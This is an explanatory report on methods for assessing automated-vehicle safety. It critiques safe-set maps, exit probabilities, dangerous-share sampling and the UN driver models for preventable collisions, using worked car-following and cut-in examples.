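In their 2022 paper on adversarial tests, Weng and colleagues simulated a car following another vehicle on a straight three-lane road. They tested two driving programs, one that always stayed in its lane and one that could change lanes. Five testing policies controlled the vehicle ahead. The table gives the collision rates over 1,000 runs with uniformly drawn starting states.

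| Behaviour of the vehicle ahead | Lane-keeping program | Lane-changing program |
|---|---|---|
| Holds its lane and speed | 5.0% | 3.9% |
| Brakes to a stop | 9.0% | 5.1% |
| Cuts in from the next lane, then brakes | 17.8% | 16.4% |
| Predicts the tested car's path and closes in | 21.3% | 22.0% |
| Neural network that has learned to cause crashes | 41.0% | 40.7% |

The neural network causes the most collisions, but it misses some failures. In 7% of the state range, the lane-changing program is safe against the network but unsafe against the policy that cuts in and then brakes. In one example, the other vehicle starts 10 metres ahead in the next lane, travelling 15 m/s faster than the tested car. The network cuts in and brakes too early, so the tested car stops in time. The simpler policy stays in the next lane longer and causes a collision.

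Overall collision rates don't show these failures, but rates broken down by starting state would, just as a safe set does. Most of the benefit of a safe set here comes from keeping the results for different starting states separate. It adds only the condition that the car stays inside the set.

The size of each map can be calculated from the published overlaps between them. For the lane-changing program, the shares of the range outside the five safe sets are 3.9%, 5.1%, 16.4%, 22.0% and 40.7%, which match the collision rates to the last digit. Close agreement makes sense because the starts were uniform and the policies followed fixed rules, so a given start would usually end the same way.

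But the match is closer than independent samples would normally produce. With 1,000 runs, chance typically moves a rate of 40.7% by about 1.6 percentage points. The maps and the collision rates therefore probably share data, so the match is weak evidence that one method confirms the other.

The maps were also coarse. Each cell covered gaps within 5 metres and speeds within 5 m/s of its centre, so B's smallest safe gap of 19.3 metres could appear as anything from about 14 to 24 metres.

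### Recorded and simulated driving

In a 2021 study, Weng and colleagues mapped vehicles from driving data instead of choosing the starting states. Their data included the highD dataset, which contains the paths of human-driven cars and trucks on German highways. For simulated driving, they used the open-source traffic simulator SUMO and a Euro NCAP braking test with 48 scenarios. They also used Waymo's public driving data and the autopilot in CARLA.

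The SUMO simulations and the braking test compared two versions of the Intelligent Driving Model (IDM), a standard formula for following another car. IDM_0 aims for a gap of only 0.1 seconds plus half a metre, but can brake at 9 m/s². IDM_1 aims for 4 seconds plus 4 metres, but brakes at no more than 2 m/s².

The next table gives the car-following results, including each map's density of safe states and its occupancy, the share of the studied range that it fills. The braking test used a smaller range of gaps and speeds than the SUMO test, so occupancy is comparable only within each test.

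| Data | Driver | Distance without a collision | ε per 10,000 transitions | Density | Occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| highD | Human, cars | 3,276 km | 0.57 | 7.7 | 58% |
| highD | Human, trucks | 552 km | 2.98 | 2.0 | 44% |
| SUMO | IDM_0 | 5,726 km | 0.77 | 1.8 | 26% |
| SUMO | IDM_1 | Had collisions | 0.51 | 2.0 | 33% |
| Braking test | IDM_0 | Had collisions | 13.0 | 0.8 | 20% |
| Braking test | IDM_1 | Had collisions | 4.9 | 2.5 | 6% |

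Weng and colleagues say that one vehicle is safer than another only if it has a lower exit probability, a higher density and a larger occupancy. In SUMO, IDM_1 does better than IDM_0 on all three. They call IDM_1 the mostly safer program because it avoids short following distances, but explain that this caution also makes its safe region smaller when the car ahead brakes aggressively, as in the braking test.

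The explanation fits how the two programs brake. Suppose each is travelling at 20 m/s when a car doing 15 m/s cuts in, as in B's example, and that car can brake at 8 m/s². Braking immediately and as hard as possible, IDM_0 would need a gap of about 8 metres to avoid a collision, and IDM_1 would need about 86 metres. IDM_1 has enough room to brake when the gap is long, but it can do little if another car suddenly shortens the gap.

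This does not make IDM_1 the safer program in SUMO, where it had collisions and IDM_0 had none in 5,726 km. One collision could be chance, since two programs with equal collision rates that drove equal distances would be equally likely to have it. But if only IDM_1 has collisions, that is evidence against ranking it as safer, and the set measure gives that evidence too little weight.

Because the map leaves out failed runs, collisions shrink it, but the remaining data can still have a low exit probability. A program with more recorded transitions also gets a lower ε, even if it drives no better.

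Averaging ε over every order of the transitions should penalise failures. In a record of 100,000 transitions, one failed transition would raise the average about tenfold. But the weights in the published algorithm give a record with one failed transition an ε about one-eighth that of a clean record of the same length. If Weng and colleagues used those weights for the table, their comparison would favour a program that crashed.

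The amount of data also explains other differences. Weng and colleagues describe the truck drivers in highD as more dangerous than the car drivers, partly because the truck drivers' ε is about five times higher. But neither group had a collision, and the cars covered about six times the distance. In a map that includes nearby vehicles and pedestrians, Waymo's car has an ε 11 times that of the autopilot in the CARLA simulator. But Waymo's data covered 41 km and CARLA's covered 399 km, so the higher ε is not evidence that CARLA's autopilot is safer.

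### Exit probabilities and mileage bounds

Weng and colleagues report that ε is "mostly ten-thousand times smaller" than the failure rate inferred from mileage, and argue that the mileage method overestimates risk. But in their own results, the ratio of that failure rate to ε is much smaller than ten thousand.

| Data | Failure bound per mile | ε per transition | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUMO, IDM_0 | 0.0019 | 0.000077 | 25 |
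| highD, cars | 0.0034 | 0.000057 | 59 |
| highD, trucks | 0.0199 | 0.000298 | 67 |
| Waymo | 0.2386 | 0.000886 | 270 |
| CARLA | 0.0275 | 0.000081 | 340 |

Another set of highD results, for traffic on all sides, gives a ratio of about 500,000 as printed. The ratio is probably this high because of a misprint in the column heading, which divides the values of ε by 10,000. At the 59 transitions per mile implied by the first highD results, the 334 miles driven in this comparison would give an ε of about 0.00035. That is close to the table's value of 0.0004 before the division, so the true ratio is probably about 50.

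Even the smaller ratios do not show that the mileage method overestimates risk. Both columns use the formula for a test without failures, at 99.9% confidence, but a trial is one mile for the mileage bound and one transition for ε. A record with 25 transitions per mile therefore gives a per-transition bound about 25 times smaller than the per-mile bound. Recording the same drive twice as often would roughly halve ε without any change in the driving.

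Converting the per-transition bound to a per-mile bound removes the difference. For IDM_0, 25 transitions per mile times 0.000077 per transition is 0.0019 per mile, the same as the mileage bound. The mileage bound is for collisions and the per-transition bound is for any exit from the map, but the map does not make the estimate more precise.

### What a map adds

The better argument for maps is that one number cannot fully describe a vehicle's safety. In *A Formal Safety Characterization of Advanced Driver Assist Systems*, Weng, Zhu and Redmill (2022) make this argument for car-following systems, including Comma AI's driver assistance system, Openpilot. They map the states in which each system stays safe when the car ahead brakes at a constant rate.

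The robot simulation shows how knowing where failures occur can help an engineer. The barrier function's safe region was calculated on the assumption that the robot could adjust its acceleration continuously, but in the simulation it could do so only every tenth of a second. Weng and colleagues found that the calculated and measured boundaries agreed when the robots were moving apart, but that robots heading towards each other needed extra room. An engineer could not have found where the calculation was wrong from the overall collision rate of 1.089%.

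In another simulation, Weng and colleagues placed the tested car between two others and compared a program that braked at 10 m/s² with a version of IDM that braked at no more than 4.67 m/s². The harder-braking program had a 9% larger safe set for the car ahead, but a 15% smaller one for the car behind, which had less time to react. The combined sizes differed by less than 4%, so the total doesn't show this trade-off, much as a single collision rate doesn't show the different weaknesses of A and B. Weng and colleagues warn for similar reasons that a program with a larger safe set is not necessarily safer.

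A manufacturer can also use the boundary of a map to set operating limits. B's maker could use the 19.3-metre result to decide how much room B should leave when it changes lanes, or to make B slow down earlier when a car in the next lane might cut in. B's 20% collision rate in close cut-ins can't be used this way because it doesn't specify a distance.

A map of safe states can sometimes rank two driving programs without any traffic data. In CARLA, Weng and colleagues compared a cautious program with an aggressive one at speeds up to 16 m/s and gaps up to 60 metres. The cautious program's safe set contained all of the aggressive program's. So within that range, and to the extent that the maps are accurate, the cautious program is at least as likely to start in a safe state, whatever the traffic mix. It could still have more collisions if it handled states outside its safe set worse.

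Maps can also show how much of the safe set a fixed catalogue of tests covers. In the same study, the standard Euro NCAP braking scenarios covered only a small part of it and were too mild to push the tested car into critical situations. A tester could therefore see a car pass all of them and still not know where it begins to fail.

Maps made with different testing policies should eventually agree if the policies allow the same critical actions. The robot simulation met this condition by design, because both policies had the same acceleration limits, and its results support the prediction. At larger values of ε, the chasing policy gave a smaller safe set than the ordinary one, but at 0.001 the two sets were about the same size. The chasing policy also needed fewer runs.

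Other tests did not show this agreement. The five policies for the car ahead gave five different maps. IDM_1 had a larger safe region than IDM_0 in SUMO but a smaller one in the braking test. These results do not contradict the theorem, because the policies allowed different actions or put the cars in different situations.

### Very rare collisions

Using safe sets does not reduce the number of clean runs needed to show that a failure probability is below a given level. It takes 201,000 clean runs to show that a vehicle collides less often than A, and the same number to show that the probability of leaving a safe set is below A's collision rate. When the tester chooses the starting states, the published maps go no lower than ε = 0.001 or 0.01, and 0.001 is 67 times A's collision rate.

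The meaning of ε also depends on how the tester draws those states. Suppose a tester draws 2,302 encounters from the original traffic, enough for ε = 0.001 at 90% confidence. The sample has a 79% chance of containing no close cut-ins. Vehicle B collides in one of every five close cut-ins, but it would pass the test 95% of the time, and the accepted set would then include close cut-ins. If the tester drew ordinary following, hard braking and close cut-ins equally often, B would almost certainly fail.

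Each result is correct for the distribution that produced it. B collides in fewer than one in 1,000 ordinary encounters, but more often than that in the equal test. Reporting ε without the distribution of starting states is therefore as misleading as reporting a collision rate without its scenario distribution.

Testing mostly from dangerous starting conditions finds such problems quickly, and a map allows this without weighting. If A collides in 5% of close cut-ins, about 60 such runs give a 95% chance of at least one collision. A falsification search also finds problems quickly, but neither method measures how often they will cause collisions on the road.

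Small exit probabilities also accumulate over time. The goal of the robot study is to find states where the vehicle stays safe indefinitely with high probability, but its formal definition limits only the probability of leaving in one step. If ε is 0.001 per step and the steps are independent, the chance of staying inside for 100 steps is 0.999^100, or about 90%. At ten steps per second, 100 steps is ten seconds of driving, and after 100 seconds the chance falls to about 37%.

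Steps in real driving are not independent. A vehicle near the middle of its safe set may stay inside it for hours, while one in a bad cell may leave almost immediately. The calculation shows only how weak the guarantee is if the tester knows nothing except ε.

A guarantee for long periods needs a far smaller ε. Under the same assumption, keeping the chance of an exit below 5% for a million steps, or about 28 hours, requires an ε of about 0.00000005. Establishing this at 90% confidence would take about 45 million clean runs. Weng and colleagues' 2022 paper defines ε for a whole run instead of a single step, so the risk doesn't accumulate within a run, though it still does over successive encounters.

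An exact safe set, such as the one calculated for B, does not have this problem because its exit probability is zero, but no finite number of runs can show that the exit probability is zero for a black box.

### Unrecorded conditions

A car-following map with only a gap and two speeds leaves out the weather, the road surface and many other conditions. Suppose a wet road halves how hard B and the car ahead can brake. In the cut-in at 20 and 15 m/s, B then needs a gap of 38.5 metres instead of 19.3. A starting gap of 25 metres is therefore safe on a dry road and unsafe on a wet one, but both cases are the same point on the map.

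If only one run in 1,000 takes place on a wet road, a test with ε = 0.001 could easily accept the 25-metre start. The tester could instead require 38.5 metres in all weather, but would then classify many safe dry-road states as unsafe. If the tester can measure road friction, adding it to the state solves this problem but gives the state another dimension.

A collision rate measured on the road includes wet days as often as they occur during the test, even if nobody records the road's friction. This gives a usable average for that traffic and weather but does not show how B behaves on a wet road. A simulated collision rate includes only the weather that the tester simulates.

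The map also leaves out the vehicle's memory, though two cars with the same gap and speeds can react differently if they have different histories. A program may brake late because it has wrongly tracked the car ahead, in which case its memory makes it less safe than the current gap and speeds suggest. This casts doubt on the argument by Weng and colleagues that using a vehicle's history can only improve safety in car following, and that a map without it therefore describes the worst case.

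Some starting states are also difficult to create with a real car. A tester can easily start with two cars travelling at the same speed, but not with the tested car going far faster than the one just ahead. A lane change can produce some of these harder states. Weng and colleagues suggest that the hardest ones to create are usually so dangerous that they need no testing. This is reasonable for a gap of nearly zero, but it does not help find the boundary between safe and unsafe gaps.

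### More road users, more cells

Adding the missing conditions soon makes a map too large to examine in detail. In the robot simulation, the final six-dimensional grid has about 250,000 cells. With ten cells per dimension, the 17-dimensional maps that Weng and colleagues made from the Waymo and CARLA data would each have 10^17 cells. Checking all the cells in one map at a billion per second would take about three years.

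The maps for Waymo and CARLA each filled only about 1% of that space, and most of the volume within them contained no recorded observations. A small ε therefore gives almost no information about rare combinations outside the recorded region, such as a close cut-in while a pedestrian steps into the road.

A tester could still validate a 17-dimensional set with 2,302 clean runs, but they would leave nearly every cell untested.

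Larger cells reduce the number needed. With two cells per dimension, 17 dimensions need only 131,072 cells, fewer than the robot simulation used. But a 50-metre range of distances to the car ahead would then have two cells, each 25 metres wide. B's boundary at 19.3 metres would fall inside the nearer cell, so the map could not separate safe gaps from those that end in a collision.

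## Measuring the dangerous share of scenario space

Zhou and colleagues use random sampling to estimate the dangerous share, which is the fraction of a bounded scenario space in which a vehicle crashes or comes too close to crashing. A random sample is enough for this estimate, even though a 17-dimensional space has too many cells to inspect one by one. The estimate doesn't depend on how often each scenario occurs in traffic, so it requires no recorded driving.

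### Time to collision

To decide when a vehicle is too close to crashing, they use the time to collision:

time to collision = gap / (speed of the car behind − speed of the car ahead)

If vehicle B travels at 20 m/s and the car 15 metres ahead travels at 15 m/s, the time to collision is 15 / 5 = 3 seconds. If vehicle B is not the faster one, the time to collision is infinite, even at a gap of two metres. Each scenario is rated by its lowest time to collision during the run, because the value drops if the car ahead starts to brake. In the comparison of exact and sampled results below, a scenario is dangerous if this lowest value is one second or less. The later experiments sort scenarios into several levels of danger, up to a time to collision of five seconds.

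The sampling procedure for car following has four steps:

1. Set the limits. Zhou and colleagues use gaps from 5 to 100 metres, speeds from 0 to 40 m/s and accelerations from −4 to 2 m/s².
2. Draw a starting gap, two starting speeds and one acceleration of the car ahead for every 0.2-second step, giving all values within the limits the same chance.
3. Simulate the tested vehicle's response and record the lowest time to collision.
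4. Divide the number of dangerous runs by the total.

For more complex traffic, they describe every situation with at most three lanes and six surrounding road users. A pedestrian crossing the road is treated as a road user who changes lanes without moving forward, and a red light as a stationary vehicle. The run stops when the tested vehicle changes lanes, which keeps the number of dimensions down but means the test misses any danger the lane change leads to.

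### Why the safe scenarios can form a convex set

For some vehicles, the dangerous share can be calculated exactly. Suppose the tested vehicle follows a linear rule, meaning that its acceleration is a weighted sum of the gap and the two speeds, plus a constant. Every later gap and speed is then also a weighted sum of the starting values and the accelerations of the car ahead. With a threshold of η seconds, a moment is safe if

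gap > η × (speed of the car behind − speed of the car ahead)

This inequality is linear, so the scenarios that satisfy it lie on one side of a flat boundary. A safe scenario must satisfy it at every time step, so the safe region contains only scenarios on the correct side of every boundary. Such a region is always convex, which means that any scenario on a straight line between two safe scenarios is also safe. Software can calculate the region's volume by cutting it into simplices, which are triangles generalised to more dimensions.

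Real braking is often not linear. Vehicle B brakes at a constant 6 m/s² until it stops, and its safe scenarios are not convex. Suppose B is travelling at 20 m/s and the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s² until it stops. B is safe 34 metres behind a stationary car and 9 metres behind a car travelling at 20 m/s. Halfway between these two starting conditions, B is 21.5 metres behind a car travelling at 10 m/s but needs a gap of 27.1 metres, so it collides.

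### Exact and sampled results

Zhou and colleagues compared the exact calculation with up to a million sampled runs of a linear cruise controller.

| Length of run | Dangerous share, exact | Dangerous share, sampled | Computing time, exact | Computing time, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 3.59% | 3.63% | 0.08 s | 10 s |
| 0.6 s | 4.90% | 4.93% | 3 s | 14 s |
| 1 s | 6.77% | 6.73% | 36 min | 18 s |
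| 5 s | Over an hour | 17.21% | Over an hour | 47 s |

Sampling stayed within about 1% of the exact results wherever both were available. Two approximations designed for convex regions were slower than sampling and had errors of 7–9% and 23–32%. Sampling also works for black boxes, since it does not rely on convexity.

The dangerous share rises with run length because a longer run has more time to become dangerous. Shares are therefore comparable only between runs of the same length.

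At a dangerous share of 17.21%, about 480 runs are enough to estimate the share with a relative standard error of 10%. Estimating vehicle A's collision rate in ordinary traffic to the same precision takes 6.7 million runs, because collisions on the road are much rarer.

In another experiment, a longer desired following time reduced the share of crashes, as expected. Most multi-lane scenarios had a time to collision below five seconds, whereas most single-lane scenarios did not. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that multi-lane driving is much more hazardous. A simpler explanation is that placing and moving more vehicles at random creates more close encounters, which real drivers would mostly avoid.

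### Ranking six production vehicles

Zhou and colleagues then ranked six production vehicles with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. They did not test the cars themselves. They fitted a linear rule to field recordings of each one and ran the rule in five-second simulations:

acceleration = k₁ × (gap − desired time gap × own speed) + k₂ × (speed of the car ahead − own speed)

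The table lists the vehicles from the smallest dangerous share to the largest. Their labels are unrelated to vehicles A and B in the running example.

| Rank | Vehicle | k₁, response to the gap | k₂, response to the speed difference | Desired time gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Veh_C | 0.001 | 0.308 | 0.5 s |
| 2 | Veh_E | 0.003 | 0.257 | 2.2 s |
| 3 | Veh_D | 0.006 | 0.249 | 2.0 s |
| 4 | Veh_B | 0.004 | 0.241 | 2.4 s |
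| 5 | Veh_F | 0.012 | 0.168 | 2.4 s |
| 6 | Veh_A | 0.018 | 0.156 | 1.4 s |

The safest vehicle in this ranking has the shortest desired time gap. Zhou and colleagues suggest that its strong response to speed differences may partly explain this. The whole ranking follows k₂ exactly, which makes sense for short runs because the speed difference determines how quickly the gap closes.

Longer runs could change which scenarios count as dangerous. Suppose Veh_C is travelling at 20 m/s when a car at 15 m/s cuts in 15 metres ahead and holds its speed. Under the fitted rule, Veh_C starts braking at only 1.5 m/s². After five seconds it is about 2.5 metres behind, with a time to collision of 2.4 seconds, so the run counts as safe. At about ten seconds it hits the other car. The real car might well brake harder or warn its driver, which the linear rule leaves out.

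The definition of the scenario space may also favour Veh_C. The exact calculation excludes any scenario in which the tested vehicle's rule gives a braking rate above 4 m/s², even if a crash is certain. The sampling results in the earlier comparison appear to exclude these scenarios too. In the full range of gaps and speeds, at least 4.7% of starting states already have a time to collision of one second or less, a larger share than the 3.6% reported for 0.2-second runs.

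If the ranking used the same limits, the six vehicles were tested on different sets of scenarios. Veh_C's rule requires braking at more than 4 m/s² once the closing speed reaches about 13 m/s, while Veh_A's doesn't require this until about 20 m/s or more. Many of the fastest approaches would then count against Veh_A but be missing from Veh_C's total.

### A collision rate with equal weights

The dangerous share has the same form as the collision rate per run:

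dangerous share = ∫ (1/V) · 1{danger in x} dx

The dangerous share uses 1/V in place of the scenario probability P(x), where V is the volume of the whole scenario space. It is therefore a rate under a uniform scenario distribution, and it counts all dangerous scenarios, not just collisions. Zhou and colleagues warn against comparing it directly with published crash rates, but argue that the two measures rank highly automated vehicles in about the same order.

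They start from the fact that a scenario affects the ranking of two vehicles only if it is dangerous for one and safe for the other. If all such scenarios are about equally likely in traffic, weighting them by probability multiplies the difference between the vehicles by a constant, so the ranking stays the same. They expect this to hold approximately when both vehicles are good, because scenarios that are dangerous for only one of them should be few and rare. If one vehicle is much worse, they expect it to rank lower on both measures.

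But some rare scenarios are much rarer than others. Vehicles A and B differ in how they handle hard braking and close cut-ins, and hard braking is 99 times as common as close cut-ins. As shown earlier, A has the lower collision rate in the original traffic, but B has the lower rate when cut-ins are ten times rarer. The dangerous share does not depend on traffic, so it would rank the vehicles the same way in both cases and must be wrong in one of them. This would still be true if both vehicles were 100 times less likely to collide in every kind of encounter, because both collision rates would be divided by 100 and the rankings would not change.

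The simulated car ahead also moves differently from cars in real traffic. Its acceleration changes at random every 0.2 seconds, so hard braking and speeding up largely cancel out. With independent draws between −4 and 2 m/s², the average acceleration over five seconds is between −2 and 0 m/s² in more than 99% of runs. The sample therefore contains almost no sustained hard braking, although hard braking causes about two thirds of A's collisions in traffic. A dangerous pattern that fills a tiny part of the space is still rare in the sample, although Zhou and colleagues say that equal sampling eliminates the curse of rarity.

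The two measures must agree if every scenario that is dangerous for one vehicle is also dangerous for the other. The results for the six production vehicles are weak evidence of this, since the higher-ranked vehicles generally have smaller shares at every threshold. But these shares are totals, and two vehicles with different totals can still fail in different scenarios.

### Units and limits

The dangerous share also depends on the variable used to measure the space. Suppose speeds range from 0 to 40 m/s and a vehicle is in danger above 30 m/s. The dangerous share is 10/40, or 25%, if the space is measured in speed, but (1,600 − 900) / 1,600, or 44%, if it is measured in speed squared. Speed squared is a reasonable choice because braking distance is proportional to it.

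Changing the units can reverse a ranking even though each vehicle is in danger at the same speeds as before. Suppose a second vehicle is in danger only below 12 m/s. Its dangerous share is 30% when measured in speed, worse than the first vehicle's 25%, but 9% when measured in speed squared, much better than the first vehicle's 44%.

The dangerous share also depends on the limits of the space. With gaps up to 60 metres, as in the earlier range, B has less than the gap it needs in 15% of the space. Raising the maximum gap to 120 metres halves this to 7.5%, because B never needs more than 48 metres at those speeds. A dangerous share is therefore useful for comparing two versions of the same software over a fixed space, but its size means little without the limits and units.

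In some of the dangerous scenarios, no vehicle could avoid a collision. Zhou and colleagues accept this and argue that the comparison is still fair. International regulators have instead tried to separate avoidable collisions from unavoidable ones.

### Preventable collisions under UN rules

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157*, in force since January 2021, covers automated lane keeping systems, which can take over driving on motorways. It divides three types of critical scenario into preventable and unpreventable ones:

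- **Cut-in:** another vehicle suddenly merges in front.
- **Cut-out:** the vehicle ahead suddenly leaves the lane, which may reveal a slower or stationary one.
- **Deceleration:** the vehicle ahead suddenly brakes.

A collision counts as preventable if a simulated "competent and careful" human driver would avoid it. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* explains that an automated system must avoid preventable collisions but need only reduce the severity of unpreventable ones. However, UNECE expects automated systems to avoid some collisions that it classes as unpreventable for humans.

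The regulation offers two driver models as guidance. In the first, the driver notices a cut-in when the other car's centre is more than 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane. The driver brakes only if the time to collision is below two seconds, and takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. Braking reaches its full strength of 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s², 0.6 seconds later.

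The table applies this model to a cut-in at 20 and 15 m/s, with the other car holding its speed. It starts when the other car passes the 0.375-metre limit.

| Stage | Duration | Reduction in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the risk | 0.40 s | 2.00 m |
| Delay before braking | 0.75 s | 3.75 m |
| Braking builds up | 0.60 s | 2.54 m |
| Full braking until the speeds match | 0.36 s | 0.49 m |
| Total | 2.11 s | 8.78 m |

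The collision is therefore preventable if the initial gap is at least 8.8 metres. At the same speeds, B's safe set starts at 19.3 metres, because it allows for the other car braking as hard as it can. If a car cuts in at 15 metres, the collision is preventable under the regulation, but the situation is outside B's safe set.

The 8.8-metre boundary is the same whether the tester measures speed or speed squared, because that choice changes the size of a region but not which scenarios are in it. The boundary does depend on the assumed reaction time and braking strength, and on how the tester describes the cut-in. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) criticises the regulation's method for assuming particular descriptions of the three scenario types without further consideration.

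### Testing the driver models against people

Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, checked both driver models against 38 real cut-ins in the United States that nearly ended in a crash. They reconstructed each event from video and radar, then replaced the driver's braking with each model's response. With no response, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a collision.

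The first model crashed in three of those 24 events, although the real drivers had avoided a crash in all 24. It braked later than the driver in 27 of the 34 events in which it braked, and its median delay was 0.5 seconds. In all three crashes, the other car moved sideways quickly. The model always takes the same time to react, however urgent the situation.

The second model predicts the other car's path and brakes in proportion to the risk. It had no crashes, but it braked earlier than the driver in 28 of the 38 events, by more than two seconds in five of them. In one event it braked for a car two lanes away. Olleja and colleagues conclude that the first model is not careful enough and that the second may be too careful.

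The sample is small and leaves out distracted drivers and those who steered to avoid a crash. Choosing near-crashes also favours the human drivers, since they all avoided a collision. This bias is probably small, because only three of the 685 events the sample was drawn from were crashes. Olleja and colleagues think the drivers were closer to average than to competent and careful, and may even have been less safe than average. If so, a good model should have braked earlier than they did.

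An unrealistic driver model puts the boundary between preventable and unpreventable collisions in the wrong place. In the cut-in example, the regulation's model needs a gap of 8.8 metres to avoid a collision, but a driver who reacted half a second sooner would need only 6.3 metres. Collisions from gaps between 6.3 and 8.8 metres would therefore count as unpreventable under the regulation's model, though this driver could avoid them. An overly careful model can instead require a system to avoid collisions that no competent driver could.

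### The newer UN rules

In June 2026, the UN forum responsible for vehicle regulations adopted broader rules for automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), an automated system must drive at least as well as a competent human. Manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, show that their simulators are credible and monitor their vehicles after release.

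UN Regulation No. 185, one part of the rules, cannot take effect before late January 2027, because the United Nations (2026) received the draft on 28 July and gave countries six months to object. UN News had expected the rules to enter into force within about a month.

The new rules do not set a boundary like the one in the worked cut-in example. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems Current State of Play* (2026) explains that manufacturers must present a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, instead of passing prescribed tests. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a Japanese official who co-chaired the drafting group also said the rules rely less on strict pass/fail criteria.

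Manufacturers may therefore have to decide for themselves what a competent and careful driver would do. Under a proposed amendment summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, they would be asked to explain their choice but could use any of several approaches, including driver models, with none presumed better than the others. The guidance is due for possible adoption in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

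This flexibility lets manufacturers replace a poor driver model with a better one, but it also makes their results harder to compare. For the same cut-in, one manufacturer could set the boundary at 8.8 metres and another at 6.3, and each could argue that its figure represents a competent and careful driver.
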